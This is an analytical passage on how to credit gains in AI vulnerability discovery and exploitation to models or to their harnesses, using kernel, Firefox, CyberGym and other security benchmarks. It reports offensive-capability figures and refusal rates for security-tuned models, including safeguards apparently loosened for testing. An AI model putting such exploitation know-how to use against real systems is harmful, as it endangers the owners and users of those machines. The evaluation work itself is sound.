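A search for unknown bugs in live software does not have that problem. OpenAI's *A thousand fewer paths to root*, published in November 2026, describes an automated pipeline that searches the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system. Two kinds of agent, scouts and analysts, look for vulnerabilities. Later stages confirm that each one is real, assess whether an attacker could exploit it, and write a patch. A single run confirmed and patched 948 vulnerabilities that would let someone with limited access to a machine gain greater privileges. The run cost $1.2 million in model use, or roughly $1,280 per vulnerability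 according to Kovacs (2026) in *AI Agents Got Root on Linux via 948 Kernel Flaws*.

The model was GPT-6 Cyber, which OpenAI released to selected customers the next day. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Releases GPT-6 Cyber to Approved Defenders and Rates It Critical* (2026) reports that an older model, GPT-5.6 Sol, exploited 166 vulnerabilities in the same research harness. GPT-6 Cyber therefore exploited 782 more vulnerabilities than GPT-5.6 Sol, or 5.7 times as many. OpenAI's report states the general conclusion in a heading, "Stronger models find more vulnerabilities".

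Replacing GPT-5.6 Sol with GPT-6 Cyber had by far the largest effect on yield of any model swap described here. The yield counts only flaws in real software for which the model produced a working exploit, so false alarms can hardly inflate it. Going back to GPT-5.6 Sol would reduce the yield by 82% but still leave the pipeline's owner with 166 ways to take over a Linux machine, more than an attacker needs.

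In a pipeline, a bug counts only if it gets through every stage, so small advantages multiply. A model that did about 1.55 times as well at each of four successive stages would have a final count 5.7 times as high, so GPT-6 Cyber's factor of 5.7 does not mean that it is 5.7 times as good at any one job. GPT-6 Cyber reproduced 1,724 vulnerabilities and exploited 948 of them, or 55%. The same two counts for GPT-5.6 Sol would show whether the new model gained more by finding bugs or by exploiting the ones it found.

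The comparison also changes both the model's generation and its specialisation. GPT-5.6 Sol is a general model, while GPT-6 Cyber is a security-tuned version of GPT-6 Astra, a general model from the next generation. OpenAI's *GPT‑6 Cyber* describes the tuned model as trained to find and validate exploitable vulnerabilities, which is nearly the same task as the pipeline's. An organisation that can obtain only general models can therefore expect a smaller gain from the new generation than a factor of 5.7.

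Security tuning affects how often a model refuses requests as well as how skilled it is. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the cyber defense window narrows* reports a test of how often models respond to requests for advanced security work, such as bypassing a login or gaining higher privileges. GPT-5.6 Sol completed 1.5% of the requests, and GPT-5.6-Cyber, the tuned version of the same generation, completed 95.0%. GPT-5.6 Sol could hardly have written 166 kernel exploits while refusing almost everything, so OpenAI probably ran it in the pipeline with looser safeguards than its customers get. If it still refused some requests, those refusals account for part of the gap of 782.

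Results for the tuned version give a rough idea of how much the tuning might contribute. According to The Hacker News' *OpenAI Launches GPT-5.6-Cyber* (2026), researchers had used GPT-5.6-Cyber by August to flag over 400 flaws that could lead to higher privileges in "a popular operating system kernel". If that kernel was Linux and the search was comparable, tuning alone would have more than doubled GPT-5.6 Sol's count, and the new generation would account for a further factor of at most 2.4. Both conditions are uncertain, and a flaw that could lead to higher privileges is a weaker result than a working exploit. The comparison is also uneven if maintainers had already fixed those flaws by November, because GPT-6 Cyber would then have searched a kernel with fewer easy bugs left.

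Other tests hold the tuning constant. GPT-5.6 Cyber scored 32.1% on ExploitGym and GPT-6 Cyber scored 48.5%, roughly double the odds of success. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* compares the two general models on FrontierCyber, a set of challenges on real software and hardware with no planted flaws.

| Challenges | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 14% | 63% |
| Medium | 15% | 30% |
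| Hard | 17% | 39% |
| Elite | 0% | 0% |

The new generation is clearly stronger without any security tuning, provided that Irregular ran both models in the same harness. GPT-5.6 Sol did slightly worse on the easy challenges than on the hard ones, which is unexpected if difficulty was what held it back. Refusals could explain this, as could a difficulty scale that suits people better than models. On a separate test, CyScenarioBench, the average success rate rose from 27% to 59%.

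These results make it likely that both the new generation and the security tuning contributed to the 948. OpenAI could measure how much each contributed by also running GPT-5.6-Cyber and GPT-6 Astra through the kernel pipeline, which would complete a two-by-two comparison of generation and tuning. Each run would need the same budget. If GPT-5.6 Sol also used $1.2 million, its exploits cost about $7,200 each, but if it stopped sooner, more spending would have narrowed the gap.

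### Anthropic's swaps on Linux and Firefox

Anthropic's researcher Nicholas Carlini searched the same kernel with almost no harness. He used a short script that went through every source file in the kernel and prompted Claude Code to find vulnerabilities, according to daily.dev's *Claude Code Used to Find Remotely Exploitable Linux Kernel Vulnerability*. With Claude Opus 4.6 as the model, he found a 23-year-old flaw in the kernel's file-sharing code. Maintainers have confirmed and patched five of the vulnerabilities he found. Opus 4.6 found significantly more bugs than models released only months earlier.

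"Significantly more" is much less precise than OpenAI's figures of 948 and 166. But a gain in a setup like this is easier to credit to the model, because the harness had no custom tools that might have suited one model better than another. The exception is Claude Code itself, which Anthropic builds for its own models and updates often.

Anthropic's experiment on Firefox measures exploiting bugs separately from finding them, unlike the total for the kernel pipeline. Opus 4.6 had found a set of vulnerabilities in the JavaScript engine of Firefox 147, all of which Mozilla fixed in the next version. Anthropic asked Opus 4.6 to turn them into working exploits, and it succeeded twice in several hundred attempts. Mythos Preview succeeded 181 times when Anthropic repeated the experiment. In 29 further attempts, it gained control of the processor's registers, which hold the values a program is working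 on. Controlling them is a large step towards a full exploit.

The ratio of about 90 between the two models is far higher than the ratio of 10 on ExploitGym, but it is based on only two successes by Opus 4.6, so luck alone could easily have made it two or three times too high or too low. Anthropic also counted successful attempts, whereas OpenAI counted distinct vulnerabilities. A model can exploit the same bug many times, so 181 successes may represent far fewer than 181 exploitable bugs.

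## When the harness is not really the same

Crediting a gain to the model assumes that both models ran in the same harness. Researchers use "the same harness" to describe at least three arrangements, and in some of them the harness could still affect the result considerably.

An identical harness means the same version of the code and the same prompts, tools and limits for every model. ExploitBench's main experiment ran all nine models this way. Keeping to one version takes some care. *What Does a Harness Buy?* (2026), a study of coding agents, cites a count of more than two releases a day for popular harnesses, with most changes to prompts, tools and context management. Two tests of "Claude Code" a month apart may therefore have used different harnesses.

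A shared workflow is looser because different runners carry out the work, though every model goes through the same stages with the same instructions. DeepSec, the scanner from the Conduit experiment, allows this by design. Vercel, which makes DeepSec, says in its announcement, *Introducing deepsec*, that either Claude Code or Codex can investigate the files the scanner picks out.

With adapted tools, the models share a runner and its tools, but a layer of code translates each model's requests. This is hard to avoid because models format tool requests differently. Some return a structured request in a separate field, known as a native tool call, while others write the command as ordinary text that the harness has to extract. A swap with adapters is still a reasonable test if the adapters work equally well. In *Finding the Right Fit*, Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026) describe a case where adapter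 quality may matter. They found that the model Kimi often issues malformed tool calls and did best in a harness called openJiuwen on all three of their agent benchmarks, by 5.6 to 11.1 points. They argue that much depends on whether the harness reports a failure in a form the model can use.

Even when every model is offered the same tool, some may rarely use it. In one condition of the Conduit experiment, the agents could query a map of the code. GPT-5.5 in Codex did so in every batch of files, while Gemma-4-31B in mini-SWE-agent did so in only 3 of 32 batches in each run. Cursor's logs don't show whether Composer-2.5 used the tool.

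### Twenty-four configurations in one pipeline

Galea Curmi and Wilde also ran a much larger comparison on Conduit, testing 24 configurations twice each with DeepSec's engineered prompt. All the configurations used the same workflow, but they were split across five runners. The table gives the average number of confirmed security flaws, with the count from each run in brackets. The last column is the percentage of reports that reviewers later rejected or could not confirm.

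| Runner | Model | Confirmed flaws | False reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Codex | GPT-5.6 Luna | 105.5 (105, 106) | 10.6% |
| Codex | GPT-5.6 Sol | 95.0 (101, 89) | 5.9% |
| Codex | GPT-5.5 | 86.5 (91, 82) | 6.5% |
| Claude Agent SDK | Opus 5 | 76.5 (67, 86) | 15.8% |
| Claude Agent SDK | Opus 4.6 | 65.0 (68, 62) | 20.3% |
| Claude Agent SDK | Opus 4.8 | 49.5 (35, 64) | 12.0% |
| Cursor | Composer-2.5 | 91.5 (93, 90) | 11.2% |
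| Cursor | Grok 4.6 | 80.0 (83, 77) | 8.6% |
| OpenCode | GLM-5.3-Flash | 93.5 (77, 110) | 16.8% |
| mini-SWE-agent | GLM-5.3 | 121.0 (127, 115) | 15.0% |
| mini-SWE-agent | Qwen 3.8 (27B) | 96.0 (108, 84) | 8.8% |
| mini-SWE-agent | Kimi K3 | 83.0 (83, 83) | 13.9% |
| mini-SWE-agent | Kimi K2.6 | 77.0 (72, 82) | 22.9% |
| mini-SWE-agent | GLM-5.1 | 71.5 (81, 62) | 28.4% |
| mini-SWE-agent | Minimax-M3 | 69.5 (68, 71) | 34.5% |
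| mini-SWE-agent | DeepSeek V4 Pro 0423 | 69.0 (59, 79) | 26.3% |
| mini-SWE-agent | DeepSeek V4 Flash | 58.0 (57, 59) | 30.1% |
| mini-SWE-agent | Muse Glimmer 30B | 55.5 (50, 61) | 20.7% |
| mini-SWE-agent | Qwen 3.7 Max | 54.0 (52, 56) | 33.9% |
| mini-SWE-agent | DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 | 50.0 (49, 51) | 5.5% |
| mini-SWE-agent | Inkling | 49.5 (51, 48) | 27.2% |
| mini-SWE-agent | Gemini-3.5-Flash | 46.5 (52, 41) | 12.8% |
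| mini-SWE-agent | Gemma-4-31B | 21.0 (19, 23) | 20.8% |
| mini-SWE-agent | Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite | 11.5 (13, 10) | 34.0% |

GLM-5.3 and Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite, which had the highest and lowest yields, both ran in mini-SWE-agent, so the 109.5-flaw gap between them cannot be due to different runners. GLM-5.3's 34.5-flaw lead over GPT-5.5 could be at least partly due to the runner, because GPT-5.5 used a different one. A team choosing between those two model–runner configurations can still use the figure, but it doesn't show what GPT-5.5 would find in mini-SWE-agent. Galea Curmi and Wilde acknowledge this and describe their results as measurements of configurations.

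The 24 configurations make 276 pairs, of which 112 share a runner. Of those, 93 remain after excluding pairs with unmatched reasoning settings and pairs with Qwen 3.8, whose tool-call format changed between runs. All but two of the 93 are in mini-SWE-agent, where reasoning effort could not be set comparably across models, so each model ran at its default.

Some of the 93 have clear results. GLM-5.3 found 115 flaws in its worse run and GLM-5.1 found 81 in its better run, so the newer model is almost certainly stronger in this harness. Other results are unclear. Opus 4.6 found 15.5 more flaws on average than the newer Opus 4.8, but that lead came entirely from the first run, and Opus 4.8 found 2 more in the second.

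The difference in runners also makes the false-report rates hard to interpret. All three GPT models have low rates, between 5.9% and 10.6%, but they were also the only models run in Codex, so the data can't separate the models' effect from Codex's. Galea Curmi and Wilde also stress that the models complement each other, since 38 of the 265 distinct flaws were each found by only one model. But when only GLM-5.3-Flash found a flaw, the cause may be OpenCode, which no other model used, or luck.

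*DeepsecBench* (Ubl and Dodds, 2026) reports Vercel's own test of models in DeepSec, on a different, secret codebase with 231 known flaws. Opus 5 found 57 of these at medium effort and Kimi K3 found 34 at high effort, whereas on Conduit Kimi K3 had found slightly more than Opus 5. Those two models had different runners on Conduit, but GPT-5.6 Luna and Sol, which had shared a runner there, also changed places, with Sol ahead by 71 to 53 on the new codebase. The codebase and the scoring differ enough between the studies to reverse a ranking even without unequal runners.

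An adapter can change in the middle of a study, as Qwen 3.8's did. Galea Curmi and Wilde tied each model in mini-SWE-agent to a single provider and switched fallbacks off, but they used different providers for Qwen 3.8's two runs. The model found 108 flaws in the first run, when it wrote its commands as text, and 84 in the second, when it used native tool calls. That drop of 24 is the largest change between runs for any model in mini-SWE-agent. The format may not be the cause, because GLM-5.3-Flash's count changed by 33 with no reported change in its setup. Either way, Qwen 3.8's average of 96.0 combines results from two slightly different harnesses.

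### When the model checks its own findings

Even two models in an identical copy of DeepSec would differ in more than their ability to find bugs, because each model also rejects some of its own reports before the independent review. The yield is therefore a product:

Yield = flaws found × share of them that the model keeps

To see how much the second factor matters, Galea Curmi and Wilde re-examined the 1,350 reports that twelve of the models had failed to keep. Some had no recorded verdict, but the models had explicitly rejected 1,232, and 680 of those were later judged to be true. Grok 4.6 rejected nine of its own reports, all of which were real.

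The damage is smaller than this suggests, because models often rejected a second report of a flaw they had already kept. After removing duplicates, Galea Curmi and Wilde counted 3,979 confirmed findings that the models kept and 455 that they lost entirely, a loss of about 10%. These totals include ordinary software defects as well as security flaws. The loss varied widely between models, with GPT-5.6 Sol keeping 98.2% of its valid findings and DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 keeping 77.4%.

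Differences of that size can hide a model effect. DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 and Inkling used the same runner and have almost the same yield, 50.0 and 49.5. Inkling kept 93.1% of its valid findings. If the models' keep rates also hold for security flaws alone, DeepSeek found about 65 flaws before checking and Inkling about 53. DeepSeek would then have lost nearly all of its lead of roughly 11 flaws because its checking discarded a larger share of valid findings. That stricter checking probably also explains its very low false-report rate, 5.5% against Inkling's 27.2%.

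The earlier DeepSeek V4 Pro, version 0423, had a yield of 69.0, so the 0813 version looks worse. Stricter checking could explain much of the drop, but Galea Curmi and Wilde did not audit the earlier version's rejections, so how much it explains is unknown.

None of this is a problem for the owner of DeepSec, who will use the new model for both finding and checking and wants to know the combined result. It matters when someone concludes from the yields that one model is better at finding vulnerabilities. To test that, researchers would have to swap the finder while keeping the same model as the checker. Galea Curmi and Wilde name a fixed outside judge as a next step. In Anthropic's harness for Mythos Preview, the model also ranks the files to search, so researchers would have to swap the model in one role at a time.

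### What crossed designs find

No harness is perfectly neutral, and a crossed design doesn't need one, because it measures how far the comparison depends on the choice.

CyberGym-E2E comes close to a crossed design. Shi and colleagues used four harnesses (Claude Code, Codex, Gemini CLI and OpenHands) on 615 tasks, with limits of 90 minutes and $10 per task. Claude Sonnet 4.5 ran in both Claude Code and OpenHands, and Claude Opus 4.5 ran in Claude Code. The table gives success rates for these three configurations, the model effect in Claude Code (Opus minus Sonnet) and the harness effect for Sonnet (Claude Code minus OpenHands).

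| What the agent achieved | Opus, Claude Code | Sonnet, Claude Code | Sonnet, OpenHands | Model effect | Harness effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patched a bug, given its PoC | 82.3% | 77.4% | 68.9% | 4.9 | 8.5 |
| Found a bug and triggered it | 24.9% | 18.1% | 9.3% | 6.8 | 8.8 |
| Also stopped the crash with a patch | 21.9% | 12.1% | 7.2% | 9.8 | 4.9 |
| Also passed the developers' tests | 19.2% | 10.6% | 5.4% | 8.6 | 5.2 |

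The harness matters more than the model for finding a bug, but less for finding and fixing one. Shi and colleagues trace the harness effect to how each harness reads code. OpenHands tends to load whole files into the model's context, while Claude Code searches for a pattern and reads only the relevant lines. Reading whole files uses up context and money, so part of the harness effect comes from the $10 limit. The limit also held back Opus 4.5, which is expensive and hit it in more than half of its runs.

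Opus 4.5 never ran in OpenHands, so how it interacts with the harness is unknown. The other models ran only in their own vendors' harnesses. On the full task, Gemini 3 Pro scored 22.6% in Gemini CLI, GPT-5.2-Codex 20.7% in Codex and Opus 4.5 19.2% in Claude Code. These three scores differ by less than Sonnet's two scores in different harnesses, so their order is weak evidence about the models themselves.

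*SWE-Test* has more overlap between models and harnesses. Its tasks test a skill used in finding bugs. The agent gets the source code of a real C or C++ program and must write an input that makes the program take a particular branch. In the version below, the agent can also check how close its latest attempt came. Five models ran in both Claude Code and Terminus 2, a minimal runner that gives the model only a command line. Two of the five also ran in their own vendor's harness.

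| Model | Claude Code | Terminus 2 | Vendor harness | Claude Code minus Terminus 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | 41.7% | 10.0% | – | 31.7 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 35.0% | 20.7% | – | 14.3 |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 35.0% | 3.7% | 16.7% | 31.3 |
| Qwen3.7-Max | 30.0% | 0.0% | 13.3% | 30.0 |
| GLM-5.1 | 23.3% | 1.7% | – | 21.6 |

Moving from Terminus 2 to Claude Code adds 26 points on average, more than the gap between the best and worst of these models in either harness. It also changes their ranking, with GLM-5.2 leading DeepSeek-V4-Pro by 6.7 points in Claude Code but trailing it by 10.7 in Terminus 2, a swing of 17.4 points. Doing more work didn't help in Terminus 2, the simpler harness. Kimi-K2.6 made a median of 242.5 tool calls per attempt there, compared with 68 in its vendor's harness, where it succeeded far more often.

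Some of these rates are based on few attempts. Each model had one attempt at each of 60 tasks, and the rates leave out attempts that returned no score. Kimi-K2.6's 3.7% rate in Terminus 2 reflects a single success, which implies only about 27 scored attempts. The harness effects are too large for small samples to explain them all, but differences of a few points between models in Terminus 2 are not meaningful.

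*VulnGym* (Ji, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested vulnerability detection with every combination of three models and three runners, on 31 hard cases from published security advisories. The agent gets the advisory's title and description and must identify where an attacker's input enters the code and where it does harm, each to within five lines. The table shows how many advisories each combination solved.

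| Model | Claude Code | OpenHands | MiniSWE |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 3 | 7 | 5 |
| GLM-5.2 | 4 | 2 | 5 |
| MiniMax-M3 | 4 | 5 | 5 |

DeepSeek is 1 behind GLM-5.2 in Claude Code, 5 ahead in OpenHands and level in MiniSWE. Moving from Claude Code to OpenHands raises DeepSeek's result by 4 and MiniMax's by 1, but lowers GLM-5.2's by 2. Average results differ little between models or between runners. Model and runner each account for about 18% of the variance in the table's nine results. The other 64% comes from chance and the interaction between model and runner, which a single run per configuration can't separate.

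Chance could explain much of it, since a split as uneven as 7 to 2 would occur about one time in seven if the configurations were equally good. But Ji and colleagues have other evidence that GLM-5.2 and OpenHands work badly together. Across the nine configurations, the agent returned no usable finding in 39 failures, 18 of them from this pair. When they told the agent where the input enters and asked only for the harmful operation, GLM-5.2 located 30.2% of the targets when run in Claude Code and 2.3% when run in OpenHands. Replacing DeepSeek with GLM-5.2 in OpenHands would have kept the harness identical by the strictest standard, and a reader would have blamed the model for what looks like a failure of the pairing.

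The largest interactions are in *Cyber Model Arena*, a leaderboard run by the cloud-security company Wiz. One of its categories has 176 tasks in which the agent must identify known kinds of vulnerability in source code. Scores count the best of three attempts.

| Model | Claude Code | Gemini CLI | OpenCode | Codex |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 49.4% | 12.3% | 15.1% | – |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 35.2% | 42.9% | 13.9% | – |
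| Grok 4 | 35.0% | 17.2% | 17.0% | – |
| GPT-5.2 | 9.3% | 1.3% | 23.9% | 36.6% |

Opus 4.6 leads Gemini 3.1 Pro by 14.2 points in Claude Code but trails it by 30.6 in Gemini CLI, so changing the harness shifts the difference between the models by 44.8 points. Gaps this large probably reflect a failure of communication between model and harness more than a difference in skill. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 46.6% on these tasks in Claude Code and 0.4% in Gemini CLI. But it solved 51.3% of the tasks that involve attacking a live API in Gemini CLI, so Gemini CLI had not disabled it altogether.

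### A shared harness or each vendor's own

The usual argument for a shared harness is that any difference in scores must then come from the model. The Center for AI Safety (CAIS) runs every model on its dashboard in Terminus 2 for this reason. But CAIS's *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro* also shows that a shared harness can lower some models' scores. On these coding tasks, GPT-5.4 scored 50.5% in Terminus 2 and 54.7% in Codex, and for other GPT models the gap was as large as 25 points. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 56.7% in Terminus 2, higher than the 53.4% that Anthropic had reported. Opus 4.6 therefore leads GPT-5.4 by 6.2 points in the shared harness, but trails it by 4.3 points when Anthropic's figure is compared with the 57.7% that OpenAI reported for GPT-5.4.

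Defenders of vendor harnesses can argue that a shared harness isn't neutral if it holds back one company's models, and that customers will use the models in Codex or Claude Code anyway. Vendor harnesses also matter for security testing, because a shared harness that suits a model badly will understate what an attacker could do with that model in a different harness.

But a large harness effect doesn't by itself make a shared harness unfair. A shared harness distorts the difference between two models only if it lowers one model's score more than the other's. In their case for locked harnesses, Zhang and colleagues cite HAL leaderboard results in which Claude Sonnet 4.5 fell from 68% to 34% on coding tasks when it moved from SWE-agent to a generalist harness, while GPT-5 fell from 46% to 12%. Both lost 34 points, so Sonnet led by 22 points in either harness.

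The case for vendor harnesses also assumes that each one brings out the best in its own model, and the evidence for that is mixed. *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026), a survey, finds that vendors' reported scores for recent Claude and Gemini models on coding tasks are 2 to 4 points above the best open-source results, and attributes the gap to the vendors' harnesses. METR (2026), an independent evaluator of AI systems, compared its own simple harnesses with Claude Code for Opus 4.5 and with Codex for GPT-5, and found no advantage for the vendors' products in the length of task the models could complete. In *SWE-Test*, Kimi-K2.6 and Qwen3.7-Max both did better in their vendors' harnesses than in Terminus 2, but their scores in Claude Code, which a different company built for different models, were more than double those in their vendors' harnesses. On Wiz's code tasks, three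 of the four Gemini models also did better in Claude Code than in Google's Gemini CLI.

So a test with vendor harnesses gives up control over the harness without reliably showing each model at its best. A shared harness is better for testing whether a gain comes from the model, and two or three shared harnesses are better still, because a lead that holds in all of them is unlikely to depend on any one. For estimating what an attacker could do with a model, it makes more sense to try the model in several harnesses, whoever built them, and take the highest score. Each model should then get the same number of tries, and the best-scoring configuration should be run again, because the highest of several noisy scores tends to be too high. DeepSeek-V4-Flash's score of 7 advisories in OpenHands was the best of nine single runs and would probably be lower on a second attempt.

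## Harnesses tuned to one model

Two models can have unequal chances in the same harness because developers usually write a harness while watching one model use it. They run this development model on practice tasks, read the transcripts of its failures, and change the harness until the model does better. If the model writes its answers in the wrong format, they reword the instructions or make the program that reads the answers accept more formats. If it ignores a tool, they rewrite the tool's description. If it runs out of steps or fills its context with long outputs, they raise the step limit or shorten the outputs.

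People build good harnesses this way, but each change corrects a fault of the development model, and another model may have different faults. In *One Recipe, Many Harnesses*, Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026) used an automatic procedure to tune harnesses for three models and eight programming languages. They describe a tuned harness as a "compensation layer", shaped by the demands of the language and by gaps in the model's behaviour. The harnesses for different languages also shared a core that carried over. How misleading a model swap is depends on how much of the harness compensates for one model's faults and how much would help any model.

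In an invented worst case, models A and B are equally good, but each scores 60% in the harness developers built around it and 45% in the harness they built around the other.

| | A's harness | B's harness |
|---|---|---|
| Model A | 60% | 45% |
| Model B | 45% | 60% |
| A's lead | 15 points | −15 points |

A team that uses the harness tuned to model A will report that A is 15 points better than model B, and a team that uses the harness tuned to B will report the reverse. Both teams kept the harness fixed and measured correctly, but neither gap reflects a difference in the models' ability.

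More generally, let d be A's lead when each model runs in its own harness, and let t be the number of points a model loses in the other's harness. Then:

- A's lead in A's harness = d + t
- A's lead in B's harness = d − t

The average of the two is d, so a team with both harnesses can cancel the bias by running all four combinations of model and harness, though most teams have only one harness. If the models lose different amounts, the average is off by half the difference.

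### Old harness, new model

When the two models are successive generations, the old model's harness predictably understates the gain from upgrading, and the new model's harness overstates it. In another invented example, the old model scores 60% in its own harness, the new one scores 70% in its own, and a mismatch still lowers a score by 15 points. The true gain is 10 points. In the old harness, the new model scores 55% against 60%, so the upgrade looks like a 5-point drop. In the new harness, the old model scores 45% against 70%, so the gain looks like 25 points.

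A company that puts a new model into its existing product on release day is using a harness tuned to the old model, while a developer that builds a harness for its new model and reruns the old one for comparison is using a harness tuned to the new model. OpenAI's increase from 166 exploited kernel vulnerabilities with GPT-5.6 Sol to 948 with GPT-6 Cyber would overstate the new model's advantage if the pipeline's designers had worked mainly with GPT-6 Cyber, and understate it if they had worked mainly with GPT-5.6 Sol.

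XBOW, a company that sells automated penetration testing, ran into the first situation with Claude Opus 4.7. The company tests every model it considers on the same set of open-source applications, frozen at versions in which it once found a real vulnerability. In *Smaller Bites, Bigger Meals*, Ziegler (2026) reports that Opus 4.7 found noticeably fewer vulnerabilities than earlier models when each had the same number of completions (calls to the model). Opus 4.6 wrote long scripts that tried several things at once, while Opus 4.7 took small, targeted steps and so got less done per call. When XBOW compared the models by tokens instead, Opus 4.7 did better than the earlier models.

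Galea Curmi and Wilde cite Ziegler's post as showing that XBOW had to re-prompt Opus 4.7 to realise its gains, but the post doesn't go that far. The gain per token came from changing how XBOW counted. XBOW had also begun to try a prompt that asked for more ambitious steps, but Ziegler wrote that it was too early to know whether it would work. Opus 4.7 was better than its predecessors at logging in to websites, even with the same prompt.

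The post is evidence that a limit on calls can make a new model look worse than the old one, but not that rewording a prompt fixes this. XBOW also picked the more favourable measure after seeing the less favourable one, and Anthropic had given it exclusive early access to the model. Counting tokens is still a sensible choice, since a limit on calls penalises a model for working in small steps. That doesn't explain the ExploitGym result, where Opus 4.7 also trailed Opus 4.6 but stopped long before its time ran out.

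XBOW seems to have run into the problem again. Its *AI Evaluation* page lists a later post by Ziegler titled "Grok 4.7 Is Different. So Is the Best Way to Use It."

### depthfirst's system for CyberGym

The company depthfirst published an unusually detailed account of how it tuned its CyberGym system. It worked on a development set of 50 tasks and reported the success rate after each change.

| Change | Success rate on the 50 tasks |
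|---|---|
| Starting harness with Claude Sonnet 4.5 | about 22% |
| Same harness with GPT-5 | about 30% |
| Instructions explain how the test program runs the PoC | almost 38% |
| Agent can edit and recompile the program | about 41% |
| A separate agent adds debugging statements first | 48% |
| Main agent can hand small jobs to subagents | about 51% |

The finished system solved about 53% of roughly 1,320 further tasks. By this count, the choice of model added 8 points and the changes to the harness added 21. depthfirst, which sells such systems, concludes that system design is the key driver of capability.

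The 21-point gain is probably real for the system as a whole, because the score held up on tasks outside the development set. The 8-point difference is much less certain, because on 50 tasks it amounts to only four tasks, about what chance alone could produce.

The larger problem is that depthfirst reports no run of Sonnet 4.5 in the later versions. If every change had helped Sonnet as much as it helped GPT-5, Sonnet would have reached about 43% and the model effect in the finished harness would still be 8 points. If the changes had corrected only GPT-5's faults, Sonnet would have stayed at 22% and the effect would be 29 points. The published figures are consistent with either case and with anything in between.

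The changes suggest some of each. In the starting harness, the agent would write a plausible PoC, see no crash, attribute this to a broken testing setup, and stop. Telling it that the right input would cause a crash fixed this. That information is useful to any model, but most useful to one that tends to attribute failures to the setup. The third change helped little at first because the agent rarely used its new ability to recompile the program, so depthfirst gave the job to a separate agent. A model that already used the tool without extra prompting would have gained less from the separate agent.

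After Anthropic reported about 50% for Claude Opus 4.5, depthfirst added a note that better models and better system design are "additive rather than competing". This assumes that the gain from a better model does not depend on the harness. Running Opus 4.5 in depthfirst's harness would have tested that assumption.

### A tool that only some models use

The models' uneven use of the map-querying tool in the Conduit scan shows that they differ widely in the habit depthfirst had to work around. In the full counts, GLM-5.1 falls between the two extremes.

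| Model | Batches with at least one query, run 1 | Run 2 | Total queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 38 of 38 | 32 of 32 | 259 |
| GLM-5.1 | 25 of 38 | 30 of 32 | 106 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 3 of 32 | 3 of 32 | 19 |

The counts include malformed queries and requests for help, so they overstate the number of useful queries. GLM-5.1 mostly used the tool to get broad summaries, and Gemma mostly didn't use it or called it incorrectly. A developer who tested the tool only with GPT-5.5 would have seen nothing to fix, while testing with Gemma would have led them to rewrite the tool's description, or to drop the tool and put the map in the prompt.

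Every model found more flaws without the tool, when the prompt contained a full map and some hints. The average gain was 13.5 flaws for GPT-5.5, 6.0 for Gemma, 5.5 for GLM-5.1 and 2.5 for Composer-2.5. GPT-5.5, which gained the most, was also the model that used the tool most often. Galea Curmi and Wilde suggest that querying itself hinders the agent, and that the agent lacks facts it would otherwise have had from the start. Each condition had only two runs, so the sizes of the gains are rough, but frequent use of a tool is clearly not a sign that the tool suits the model.

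### How much tuning carries over

The worry about tuning a harness on one model mostly disappears if the harness helps other models about as much. *MetaVul* (Ceka, Garg and colleagues, 2026) tested this on vulnerability detection. An optimiser agent reads earlier versions of the harness and their results, then writes a new version. A detector agent, running the same model, tries the new version on 202 pairs of functions, each made up of a vulnerable function and its patched version. A pair counts as correct only if the detector flags the vulnerable function and clears the patched one.

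After up to 15 rounds of tuning, Ceka and colleagues froze the best harnesses and tested them on 430 unseen pairs, first with the model used in tuning and then with one that wasn't. The table gives the gains in percentage points over the starting harness.

| Model used for tuning | Its own gain | Other model | Other model's gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inkling-Small | 11.9 | Nemotron 3.5 Lightning | 8.4 |
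| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 25.8 | GLM-4.7 Flash | 7.9 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 8.4 | Claude Opus 5 | 14.7 |
| GLM-5.3 | 5.6 | GPT-OSS-120B | 4.7 |

All four of the other models gained, by an average of 8.9 points, about 70% of the 12.9 points that the tuned models gained. In the Claude pair, tuning on the older model moved the comparison 6.3 points in favour of the newer one, Opus 5, contrary to the prediction that it would hold the newer model back. With 430 pairs, that shift could be chance, but it is hardly a sign of a strong bias towards the older model.

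This is the best evidence from security work against the worry, but it has limits. The reported gain is for the best harness the tuning run kept, out of five for DeepSeek and only one for GLM-5.3. Also, nobody tuned a harness for Opus 5 itself. It may have gained 14.7 points from Opus 4.6's harness when it could have gained, say, 20 from its own.

The harnesses that the tuning runs kept reduced the number of flagged functions by 31% to 49%, so much of the gain came from raising fewer false alarms. Models that raise too many false alarms will all benefit from the same correction, but it also leads them to miss more vulnerabilities. When Ceka and colleagues moved a harness from DeepSeek V4 Flash to GPT-4o, GPT-4o got 100 pairs right instead of 71, but it caught only 42.6% of the vulnerable functions, down from 57.4%. That harness might have looked like a failure in a search scored by yield.

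MetaVul does not report the difference between a model's gain from its own tuning and its gain from another model's, but this difference has been measured on simpler software tasks. *Distilling Reasoning Traces into Advisory Prompts for Software Engineering Tasks* (2026) made an advisory prompt from each of four models' reasoning, then ran every model with its own prompt and with the others'. The last column below shows the difference, t in the formula, for prompts alone.

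| Task | Gain with own prompt | Gain with another model's prompt | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predicting exceptions | 6.0 | 4.4 | 1.6 |
| Programming problems | 3.6 | 2.7 | 0.9 |
| Predicting a program's input | 3.5 | −0.7 | 4.2 |
| Predicting a program's output | 0.8 | −0.7 | 1.5 |

Across all the evaluations, models gained an average of 3.5 points with a prompt tuned to them and 1.3 points with a prompt tuned to another model. Swapping models while keeping a prompt tuned to one of them would therefore produce a false gap of about 2 points. That is enough to change the ranking of two close models, but far too little to explain a gap like the 16.5 points between Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview on CyberGym.

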